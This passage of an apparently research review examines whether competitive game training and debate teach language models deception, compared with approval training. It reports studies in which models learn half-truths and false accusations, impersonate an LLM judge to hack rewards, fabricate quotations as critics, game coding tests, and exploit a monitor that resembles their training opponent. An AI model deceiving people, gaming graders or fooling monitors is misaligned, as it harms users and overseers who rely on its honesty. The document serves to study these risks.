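The later version broke the promise about as often before it had read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finished work. Apparently it already behaved as though the grader did. The researchers also gave the model coding tasks in which the grader's preferences, on matters such as quotation marks, conflicted with those of users or developers. The model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while the balance between users and developers, with no grader involved, changed comparatively little. So the later model had not just become more obedient to whatever the documents said.

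Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report a similar trend in what models write while reasoning. They write on OpenAI's alignment blog that reasoning about rewards, grading and oversight increased during part of o3's capabilities training, including when the model played games. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic disputes their interpretation of the transcripts. The measurements by Højmark and colleagues are less exposed to this objection because they count actions and do not depend on interpreting the reasoning.

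These results concern a different kind of training from the one in dispute. The o3 run aimed at capabilities, and the documents for the honesty task say its grader gives verifiable rewards. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rough habits about what satisfies users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training environments. If so, an explicit picture of the evaluator may come more from long training on automatically graded tasks than from human approval. It would then be weak evidence that approval training leaves models little to learn from games, but any comparison should still include extra training without an opponent.

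The same procedure would work on models trained only for approval. One copy of Wen and colleagues' question-answering model could learn from documents that evaluators check every quotation against the passage, and another that they never see the passage. If both copies kept inventing quotations at the same rate, the invention would be a habit that doesn't depend on what the model believes about evaluators. For Williams and colleagues' model, the documents could state that the easily pleased users are now those who like blue. A model that had learned only to associate red with a good rating would still give its bad advice to users who like red.

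## What models learn from competitive games and whether it carries over

What a model learns from playing Werewolf matters to its overseers only if it changes how the model behaves outside the game. Carry-over is the effect of training in one setting on behavior in another. A skill learned in Werewolf might carry over to new opponents, other games or conversations with customers, and a model can improve in one of these settings without improving in the others.

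### New games

He and colleagues tested all three kinds of carry-over with Qwen3-4B. The model first learned to imitate the winning turns of three stronger models in 292 games, then went through 180 reinforcement learning updates on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. In Undercover, four players hold the same secret word and two hold a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". All six describe their word and vote on whom to remove. In Insider, the group guesses a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, then tries to work out which player already knew it.

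Three more games served only as tests. The spy in Spyfall doesn't know the location that the other players share. The spies in Resistance join missions and secretly sabotage them. In Chameleon, one player has to give a clue to a word it doesn't know. If the others catch it, it can still win by guessing the word. In all six games, a majority side looks for a smaller hidden side. The table shows how often the model's team beat Gemma-3-27B, its opponent in training.

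| Win rate | Before training | After imitation | After 180 updates of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three training games | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| Three new games | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |

The gain of about 15 points on the new games is probably too high, because the researchers report the point in training at which the model did best on those games. When they repeated the run, the model won 51.4% of the new games after 60 updates but only 38.1% after 180. Ten runs with a recipe that uses less compute averaged 45.8%, and all of them ended with a higher win rate than the imitation-trained model. Versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters gained 4 and 7 points. About 6 points is a safer estimate.

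More training made the model better at the games it practiced and worse at new ones. After 240 updates, it won 85.6% of the training games and 44.7% of the new ones.

The researchers also entered their models in a tournament of 17 competitive games against nine other models. Ratings rose for all three model sizes, mostly because of the hidden-role games and, for two of the sizes, partly because of the bargaining games. Ratings in bluffing games did not change significantly, so practice at hiding a role in conversation apparently doesn't make a model much better at bluffing in general.

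### Finding the werewolf and being the werewolf

The overall win rates combine two different skills. When the researchers separated the sides and added Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent that the model had never met in training, only one of the skills carried over:

| Win rate over all six games | Before training | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
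| Majority side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority side gained about 16 points from reinforcement learning against either opponent. The hidden side gained 22.5 points against Gemma and nothing against Qwen3.8. Each figure comes from 360 games, too few to reliably detect a true gain of about 7 points but enough to detect one of 22.

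The majority side learned to share information and vote together. It voted for a hidden player 82% of the time in the training games, up from 63%, and 64% in the new games, up from 47%. In Werewolf, one villager, the Seer, can check a player's role each night. After training, the Seer announced its findings in 63% of its speeches, up from 35%. The cooperation was sometimes crude. In one game, the Seer remarked that two players were suspiciously keen to target a villager called Shirley. The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated the remark word for word, and all four voted out a werewolf.

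With training, the hidden side shifted from false statements toward false accusations. It accused players it knew to be innocent in 34% of its speeches, up from 22%, while statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the speeches, knowing every player's role but not which version of the model had spoken. He et al. observe that players can use the game's record to disprove a false claim of fact but not an accusation. The earlier inequality for when misleading someone is worthwhile predicts the shift toward accusations, since a player gains by switching to lies that are less likely to be detected.

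The hidden side's skill may have failed against Qwen3.8 because the trained model had learned Gemma's particular weaknesses, such as which kinds of accusation Gemma tends to go along with. He et al. favor this explanation. But Qwen3.8 was already the harder opponent for the hidden side before reinforcement learning began, so it may have been too good for any improvement to show. Testing against a second unfamiliar opponent, about as easy to fool as Gemma, would help separate the two explanations.

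The hidden side's win rate against Qwen3.8 did rise earlier, from 26.7% to 37.5%, when the model imitated stronger players. So the only deceptive skill that carried over to the new opponent came from copying other models' successful games, before training rewarded winning.

On this evidence, lies that a small model has practiced on a single opponent pose little risk to overseers that don't resemble that opponent. An overseer might resemble it if a developer trained a model against Gemma and then used Gemma to monitor the finished product. Tricks that work only on Gemma would be enough to get past that monitor. The researchers also suggest that deceptive strategies may transfer only if a model trains against a more varied pool of opponents. Developers have good reasons to want such a pool, since it should improve play in general, but it would also remove the limitation that currently protects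 overseers. OpenAI already trains its separate attacker model, GPT-Red, against varied defenders.

### Winning without knowing what the opponent believes

If the hidden side had learned to work out what each opponent believed, it should have adapted to Qwen3.8 at least a little. *Beyond Successful Play* tests whether better play involves this kind of inference, using a version of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each of a match's 50 rounds, both players choose a place at the same time. The seeker gains a point if they choose the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse.

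The opponents are programs that form beliefs about the model and update them by known rules. One tracks how often the model chooses each place, and more advanced ones also account for how the model is learning from them. The researchers can read a program's belief directly, so they can check whether the model has inferred it correctly.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on recorded matches in which each decision came with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. This is imitation of correct answers, so it isn't competitive training in the strict sense. Before this training, the model lost an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker and 14.4 as hider against the most advanced opponent in the training set. Afterward it gained 2.3 points as seeker and lost only 1.2 as hider. A player who chooses at random averages 0 in this game, so the model could have stopped losing just by becoming harder to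 predict.

Another version learned to write down its forecast of the opponent before choosing, and it also improved in both roles. The researchers then asked this version for the probability that the opponent assigned to the model's next move. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the stated and true probabilities, was 0.01614, higher than the 0.01052 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The typical miss was about 13 percentage points for the model and 10 for the constant guess.

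A model can play better and still have poor beliefs about its opponent because the game has only two moves. If the opponent will choose the left-hand place with a probability of 55%, a seeker who believes the figure is 95% makes the same choice as one who has it right. The evidence on beliefs is thin because it comes from only six recorded matches of ten rounds, with questions in a different format from live play. But GPT-5.4, a much larger model, had the same difficulty in a separate test on 24 matches, with an error of 0.02717, compared with 0.01258 for a constant guess.

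The researchers also describe some exploratory reinforcement learning. After 600 updates, one model scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider against a program that repeats a winning choice and changes a losing one. It scored only +1.0 and +0.5 against the advanced belief-tracking program, and it lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles (−8.6 and −17.5). Without scores for the same model before reinforcement learning, these figures can't show how much it learned, but they do show that a model can beat a rigid opponent heavily and have no success against one that adapts.

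GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 96.3% of 54 decisions when the researchers told it what the opponent believed, compared with 66.7% when it relied on its own estimate. Using a belief seems to be easier for it than inferring one. If the same is true outside hide-and-seek, overseers should worry less about what a model can deduce about them during a conversation and more about what it reads about them in its prompt, stored memory or training data. Højmark and colleagues' results also support this, since o3 changed its behavior sharply after training on documents about its grader. However, newer models may be better at inference, and a game with two moves is a very limited test of it.

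### Questions about other people's beliefs

Another way to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a general skill of reading others is to train theory of mind directly, meaning the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for correctly answering questions about stories and conversations, with no game or opponent.

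The model learned each set of questions very well. In one set, people join and leave a conversation, so some of them miss what the others have said, and the model must say whether a particular person has a false belief. Its accuracy on this set rose from 27.0% to 91.5%. But when the model had to list everyone who knew a certain fact in the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9% after training, slightly worse than the 43.0% it scored before. On a separate set of stories, all seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2%.

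A third set asks about beliefs inside beliefs, such as where Anne thinks that Bob thinks the ball is. Sarangi and Salam trained a model on questions with one, two and three levels, then tested it on four. It answered 94.2% of the four-level questions correctly but only 73.3% of the one-level questions, which would be easier for someone who understood the stories. They conclude that the model had found patterns in the templates that generate the stories, and that these patterns happen to be more useful for the harder questions. He et al. cite a 2026 paper by the same two researchers that found the same failure when the task's structure changed.

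Training on games can also teach models to infer hidden roles. In Avalon, players vote on who goes on missions, and a hidden minority tries to make the missions fail. Zhang and colleagues rewarded models for naming each player's secret team from the record of a partly finished game. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. It improved most on later missions, when it had more votes and results to use, which suggests that it was using the evidence rather than just learning that some roles are more common. This is a better sign than success on templated stories, but the training and the test used the same game.

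Carry-over between social tasks seems to depend on how similar the tasks are. According to He and colleagues, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on six kinds of negotiation and coordination, including haggling over a price and arranging a meeting, and training on one kind helped most with others that had a similar pattern of interaction. In He and colleagues' own study, the new games had a similar pattern to the training games, since all six games are about finding or hiding a secret role.

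None of these studies suggests that a small model trained to identify werewolves in a game will be good at reading its overseers. They are less reassuring about large models, because mathematical training in large models has produced reasoning skills that carry over to new problems, as Sarangi and Salam acknowledge. Social skills might also carry over in larger models or with more varied training. To check, a developer should test for the skill in a format that the training never used. In Sarangi and Salam's study, a test in the training format would have suggested a huge improvement in understanding other people, when there was none.

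### Rewarding a model for moving votes

The hidden players in He and colleagues' experiment earned reward only for winning. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding influence itself. In their version of one-night Werewolf, the model plays the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf survives the vote. During the discussion, the Minion picks an innocent player as its target. It earns reward when the others vote for the target and not the werewolf, so the training directly rewards causing a false belief and benefiting from it.

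Qwen2.5-7B improved at this in all four of its training runs, and the share of votes going to the chosen target rose by 7.0% to 26.3%. Results for other models varied widely. In a second task, set in Avalon, the model writes one message to the other players, who vote on a proposed team once without seeing the message and again after reading it. Comparing the two votes measures the message's effect. Outcomes in the model's target direction rose by 10.6% to 21.3% across five models.

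The Avalon task is nominally a game, but its structure is close to that of approval training. The model writes one message, other models respond with approval or disapproval, and the reward depends on their response. Approval training therefore seems able to teach the same persuasive skill, provided that a message can influence the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding a change in other people's behavior, without also checking whether the model is right and whether the change is good for them, could produce "effective but misaligned influence".

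Rewarding only wins gave them unstable results. He and colleagues also rewarded only wins and losses, but their model, Qwen3-4B, improved steadily on the training games in all of their single-seat runs. The difference may come from first training the model to imitate good players, and from replaying each starting position eight times, which removes some of the luck of the deal. So it isn't yet clear how much deceptive skill a model would gain by accident when developers reward wins, and how much it would gain only if they rewarded influence on purpose.

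Zhang and colleagues also tested whether skills carry over to new opponents. They trained a model to play the whole villager side in nine-player Werewolf, with rewards for identifying roles and coordinating votes. It then played 100 games against each of nine other models, which played the werewolves. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B, up from about 10% at the beginning of training. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the skills of the majority side work against unfamiliar opponents. The test didn't include a model trained to play the werewolves, so it can't confirm or refute their finding about the hidden side. The paper also seems to be an early version, with one training curve still marked as a placeholder, so its figures may change.

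### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also adapt to competition without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder received a private description of its true abilities, delivery time and costs. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based only on the bidders' public statements. An auditor, also GPT-4o, compared those statements with the private descriptions.

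The agent reviewed one session and rewrote its own text instructions before bidding again. The researchers call this self-evolution, but they did not train the model's weights. When given no guidance on honesty, the six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 2–10% of bids before the revision and 20–48% after it. The share of their turns that contained a deceptive claim also rose, from 36–64% to 48–78%.

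The models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions even before the revision, without being told they could lie, so competition didn't introduce the deception. The experiment tested finished commercial models that had been instructed to win a contract. It therefore shows what such models already do when a prompt gives them something to compete for, but it doesn't help estimate how much risk competitive training adds. As in *Moloch's Bargain*, the competitors were also seeking an audience's approval, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a rival from that of being judged.

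Ying and colleagues argue that deception carries over to new scenarios better than honesty. They let agents revise their instructions in one scenario, guided toward either deception or honesty, and then tested them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every contract when guided toward deception, while Qwen won 67% when guided toward honesty. Nine scenarios is a small sample, and general advice to exaggerate is bound to fit more situations than honest claims about a particular product.

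Two of their other conclusions go further than the evidence. They call deception "evolutionarily stable", which in biology means that no rival strategy can displace it once it is common, but each agent revised its instructions only once. They also say that honest agents had to compensate with greater "rhetorical intensity", but they define intensity as the number of deceptive claims per session. Gemini and Kimi made more of these claims with guidance toward honesty (5.3 to 5.4 per session) than with no guidance (about 3.7), so the guidance didn't make them honest.

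The agent's new strategy is written in plain text, so an overseer can read it or delete it. Overseers lack this advantage when training changes the weights. The agents were also fairly good at identifying their own deceptive claims when the researchers asked. They found all the claims that the auditor had found, except after guidance toward deception, when Gemini missed about 33% and Qwen 30%.

### Half-truths outside the games

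The most direct evidence on ordinary conversation comes from AI-LieDar, a test that Su and colleagues published in 2025. It consists of conversations in which the model has an incentive to hide something unwelcome. For instance, a customer may ask about a product whose zipper has a known fault. A judge sorts each conversation into truthful, partly deceptive (the model conceals something or is deliberately vague) or outright false. He and colleagues ran 290 of these conversations with each version of Qwen3-4B:

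| | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Imitating good players made the model more truthful. Reinforcement learning on the games then reduced outright falsehoods from 46.6% to 30.8% and increased partial lies from 27.2% to 45.3%. The share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly. In the games too, the model made fewer false claims and more accusations that nobody could refute.

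The largest effect appears at 240 updates, by which point the model had overfitted, adapting so closely to its training games that it played other games worse. At 180 updates, the version that did so well as the hidden side against Gemma, the rise in partial lies was already too large to put down to chance, but the fall in outright falsehoods was not. It is also uncertain whether the truthful share held steady. With 290 conversations, the measured fall from 26.2% to 20.8% is compatible with both no change and a true fall of about 12 points.

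If the shift is real, it appeared in conversations that no game had rewarded, with a simulated customer the model had never played against. The hidden side's skill at winning did not carry over even to a new opponent in the same games. The style of deception therefore seems to carry over more easily than success at it, and a developer who measured only whether the model could fool new opponents would have missed the shift.

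The change would also mislead an overseer who only counted false statements. The rate of false statements fell by about a third, from 46.6% to 30.8%, but the model told the truth no more often. To notice this, an overseer has to compare what the model knew with what it told the customer, which is more work than checking its statements against the facts. The change could still help the customer, because a vague answer about the zipper may prompt another question, while a confident statement that there are no known faults probably won't.

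Part of the shift may be unrelated to deception. After reinforcement learning, the model took no action on about 4% of its turns, compared with 0.1% before. If it failed to answer a question about the zipper, it could appear to be concealing the fault. No humans took part, and GPT-6-Luna played the customer and all the judges, so the results are useful for comparing versions of the model but not for estimating how often it would deceive real people. The experiment also ended with the games, whereas a commercial developer could give the model further approval training, which might remove the new habit or make it harder to notice.

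He and colleagues also trained larger and smaller models, but their results on hidden roles and on AI-LieDar come only from the four-billion-parameter model. Their study also has no comparison model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on a task without opponents, such as mathematics. The effects could therefore come from the opponent, the hidden roles, or the 180 additional updates that rewarded only the final result.

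## Training with and without an opponent compared

Experiments on debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge, come closest to training the same model with and without an opponent. They add competition to approval training rather than replacing it, because the judge's verdict still sets the reward.

### A critic that argues back

The most direct comparison is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is approval training with an LLM judge. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen to imitate overseers less capable than the model they supervise. On its own, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems.

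They trained the model in three ways:

- **Judge alone.** The model writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward r is the share of favorable votes.
- **Debate.** The same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge votes. The solver earns r and the critic earns 1 − r, so six favorable votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
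- **Answer key.** The model earns 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. In the other two versions, the researchers used the key only to check results.

| Training | Best accuracy on unseen problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

The critic closed 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the judge and the answer key, or about 45%, which is only 21 more correct answers in every 1,000. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness of the accuracy more important, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

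Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less and less related to whether the answer was right. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that a single policy learned to hack the judge "in every setup that we tried". They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent that source is.

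This supports the claim that approval training already teaches exploitation, at least of LLM judges. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to infer what its judge would accept, because a trick that appears in nearly every answer looks more like a habit. However, when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model's ability to convince the judge carried over to unseen problems better than its mathematical ability did. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem.

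With a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same hacking behavior as the lone model. It is unclear how much of this difference was due to the opponent. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value in the debate runs. Only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore changed more slowly than the lone model, which might also have taken longer to start hacking if trained at that pace.

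An experiment with a weaker judge is less open to this objection. The researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for the shortest time with no critic, longer with a critique, and longest when the solver could also answer the critique. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Debate needed two-player training with or without the rebuttal, so a slower schedule is less likely to explain the difference between those two versions.

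An opponent may also need to keep learning to be useful. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, the solver did no better than with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic alongside the solver is essential. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated debate training by choosing the best of many sampled speeches and found that optimizing the critic added little.

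Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent. The comparison also rests on few runs, with four debate runs that used different word limits and prompts pooled against three runs with the judge alone. The answer-key figure comes from a single run.

### What the critic learned

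The critic's prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by late training it rarely conceded anything. Critics told to attack ended up behaving the same way, since both kinds earned 1 − r and therefore lost reward whenever the judge accepted a correct solution.

In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic began writing much longer replies and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words on the visible critique prevented this, though the critic could still reason privately at any length. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain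 a subtle error.

Even with a word limit, the reward scheme encouraged the critic to bluff when the judge was weak. The critic fabricated quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When told to mislead the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors, and further training didn't correct this. The same reward scheme discouraged deception in the solver. When told to give wrong answers, the solver soon ignored the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

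Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic. They compare it to a defense lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and point out that only the solver's first answer is used in deployment. But the solver and the critic are the same network with different prompts, so a company that releases the solver also releases a model that has practiced bluffing a judge. Kenton and colleagues measured mathematical accuracy and the judge's reliability but left scheming and deception to future work, so it is unknown whether the critic's habits would appear in ordinary conversation. Using separate networks would remove the concern but double the memory needed for training.

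A different design keeps the exploiter out of the released model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first train a "hacker" to find flaws in a frozen reward model. They train an "auditor" at the same time to recognize the hacker's answers from the reward model's internal activity. A new model then goes through approval training with the reward

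gated reward = R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where R is the reward model's score, A is the auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how harshly doubt reduces the reward. If R is 10 and γ is 1, an answer that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine earns 9, and one that it considers 10% likely earns 1.

The new model never plays the hacker. For Llama-3.1-8B, Beigi and colleagues report:

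| | Before RLHF | After ordinary RLHF | After RLHF with the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy when a user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Gaming the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |

The contest between hacker and auditor improved the evaluator, so competition reduced the hacking that approval training would otherwise have taught. But after training only on coding tasks, the hacker was 22.5% more sycophantic, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. This suggests that bad behavior learned on one kind of task can spread to others. The hacker was under pressure from both the reward model and the auditor, so this result doesn't establish which of them caused the spread. The auditor was also frozen during the last stage, and if Brown-Cohen and Kenton are right about fixed sources of reward, a model trained for long enough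 might learn to exploit it too.

### Persuading a judge without opposition

Debate training also makes a model more persuasive, so it helps to compare it with training a model to persuade without an opponent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama-3-8B to argue about short stories before a judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts. The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

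In debate, one copy of the model defends the correct answer to a question about the story and another defends the most tempting wrong one. In consultancy, a single model with no opponent defends an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. Both kinds of training therefore reward a model for defending wrong answers.

Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training left it about the same, although consultants became more convincing, and the share of cases in which the judge sided with them rose from 36% to about 50%. These two facts imply that the judge became more willing to accept wrong answers. Let a be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones. Since half the answers are wrong,

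judge's approval rate = (a + b) / 2

judge's accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

The judge's accuracy with consultants averaged 68% over training. If it stayed at 68% throughout, the 14-point rise in the approval rate means that the judge became 14 points more likely to accept right answers and 14 points more likely to accept wrong ones. Its acceptance of wrong answers would have risen from about 18% before consultancy training to 32% after it. In debate training, by contrast, the judge picked the wrong side less often as the debaters improved.

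This difference comes partly from what the judge sees, and only partly from how the model was trained. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants' speeches side by side, one for each answer. Averaged over training, the judge's accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate, even though the consultants had never faced an opponent. The judge was also just as accurate on debates without rebuttals as on debates with them. It apparently benefited much more from comparing two cases than from reading rebuttals.

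The two kinds of training taught different habits. Speeches by the fully trained debater contained 96% more quoted text than those of the starting model. The consultant quoted about 70% less, though that trend was noisy, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested their models with GPT-4o as the judge, which had not been used in training. Debaters' success with the original judge and with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, while for consultants the correlation was only 0.51.

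The researchers take this as a sign that debaters learned to argue informatively while consultants learned the quirks of one judge. The result is less reassuring for an overseer, because debaters can also use a skill that works on a new judge to defend a wrong answer, and training rewarded them for doing that in half their speeches. A consultant's tricks are less dangerous to an overseer who differs from the training judge.

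Later work suggests that an opponent helps only under certain conditions. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and mathematics without training any debaters. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was sufficiently able, and some weaker judges summarized the critic's reasoning without engaging with it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious criticism. They attribute the difference from their own result partly to easier problems, which the starting model could already mostly solve.

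### Three markets and no control group

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the messages that simulated customers, voters and social media users preferred. The study might seem to be another test of what an opponent adds. The models worked from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, biographies of congressional candidates and news articles, and the prompts told them to stay truthful. Each of the three markets had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

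In a second training method, the model also had to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. The table shows one model in each market, trained by this method. A separate language model checked the messages for harm three times, and the counts are rounded averages of those checks.

| Market and model | Gain over the untrained model in audience choices | Harmful messages out of 1,024 | Relative increase | Same, with a second audience |
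|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama: false claims about the product | +5.9 points | 23 → 27 | +14.0% | +46.7% |
| Elections, Llama: disinformation | +4.9 points | 52 → 66 | +26.2% | +2.0% |
| Social media, Qwen: disinformation | +7.5 points | 17 → 49 | +188.6% | +77.4% |

The sales result amounts to about four extra misleading pitches, which is too few to be strong evidence. The rise in social media disinformation is much clearer. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained by the first method and the rise from Llama trained by the second.

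The second audience was a set of simulated people described by age, education and income instead of by a biography. With this audience, populist language rose by 19.3% and false sales claims by 18.0%, averaged over both models and methods. Election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by 5.7%. The effect of training on approval therefore depends on which audience gives the approval.

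El and Zou's results don't isolate the effect of competition, because they never trained a model on an audience's approval without a rival message. To measure that effect, they would have needed to show the audience one message at a time, have it rate each one, and train on the highest-rated messages.

Kenton and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment close to this comparison, in which a judge saw two solutions and the one it preferred was rewarded. The model learned to hack this judge faster than one that scored single solutions, although both versions used the same number of judgements. Together with their debate results, this suggests that a rival makes exploitation worse when it can only offer another message, but can reduce it when it can point out flaws in the first. Extending this to sales pitches is a guess, because the tasks are very different.

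El and Zou's second method trains evaluator modeling directly, since the model has to learn what each listener thinks. Compared with the first method, harm rose more in six of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, rose less or fell further in three, and rose equally in one. On average, its messages also beat the untrained model's by a slightly larger margin than the first method's did. Practice at predicting an audience therefore made the messages more successful and somewhat more harmful, though not in every case.

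The persuasive skill that models learned from simulated listeners carried over to people. El and Zou asked human participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the gain seen with the simulated audience. A developer therefore can't assume that persuasion learned from an LLM judge will fail on human overseers.

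### When a game replaces the judge

In debate and in El and Zou's markets, the outcome still depends on an evaluator's opinion, whereas in Werewolf or poker a program determines the winner and flattery can't affect the result. A developer who uses such games instead of an LLM judge to teach social skills removes one of the conditions under which Kenton and colleagues' model, trained without an opponent, learned to impersonate its evaluator. Competitive training could then reduce the overall risk, even if the games taught some deception.

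How much approval training games could replace depends on how many skills they can teach. Kenton and colleagues contrast their own method with *SPIRAL*, where rules decide the games, and argue that training with a judge applies more widely. No rule can score a letter of condolence or determine whether a summary left out something important, so a company would still need approval training for these tasks. Even in games without a judge, the other players are usually language models, and a model that learns to fool them may learn something useful for fooling an LLM judge later.

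A fixed rule can also be a bad stand-in for what developers want. Wen and colleagues found this when they rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, which a program may pass without working. A game has the advantage that its rule defines exactly what counts as winning, as in a hand of poker.

### The missing experiment

The debate experiments vary the opponent while always keeping the judge, and El and Zou vary the training on approval while always keeping the rival. To find out how much competition adds to a model that approval training has already shaped, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment. They could start from one pretrained model, teach it to answer questions by having it imitate answers written by people, and then give five copies the same amount of reinforcement learning:

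| Copy | Half of the training | Other half of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Mathematics with known answers | Mathematics with known answers |
| Competition | Competitive negotiation | Mathematics with known answers |
| Approval | Approval training | Mathematics with known answers |
| Both | Approval training | Competitive negotiation |
| Approval and cooperation | Approval training | Cooperative negotiation |

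The answers used for imitation training should come from people, because answers from an existing chatbot would pass on the effects of its approval training to every copy. Training on mathematics keeps the amount of training equal across the arms. Liao, Tomlin and Klein's negotiation game suits the other arms because changing the parameter λ is enough to make it competitive or cooperative.

Making the training equal takes care. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used unequal learning rates. Researchers could count the text each copy produces during training, find a good learning rate for each arm in advance, and test every copy at several points instead of only at the end.

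The researchers would then ask people to judge the copies' answers to questions that have an answer key, on subjects absent from the training. These people would work under conditions like those in Wen and colleagues' study. The main score would be the share of wrong answers that people approve. Better models make their mistakes on harder questions, where people are easier to fool, so the researchers should calculate this score only on questions that all five copies got wrong. They should also report accuracy.

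Suppose that the experiment gave these rates, which are invented:

| Share of wrong answers that people approve | No competitive training | Competitive training |
|---|---|---|
| **No approval training** | 10% | 16% |
| **Approval training** | 25% | 27% in one outcome, 40% in another |

Competition adds 6 points to a model that has had no approval training. If both kinds of training together give 27%, competition adds only 2 points to the approval-trained model, and the other 4 overlap with the effect of approval training. This would support the view that competition adds little. If both together give 40%, competition adds 15 points, more than twice what it adds on its own. This would support the reply that competition brings a new risk and suggest that the two kinds of training reinforce each other. That could happen if games taught the model to hide its mistakes well enough for raters to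 start rewarding them.

A result of 31% would mean that competition adds the same 6 points whether or not the model has had approval training. This would count against the view that approval training leaves little for competition to add, though neither kind of training would increase the other's effect.

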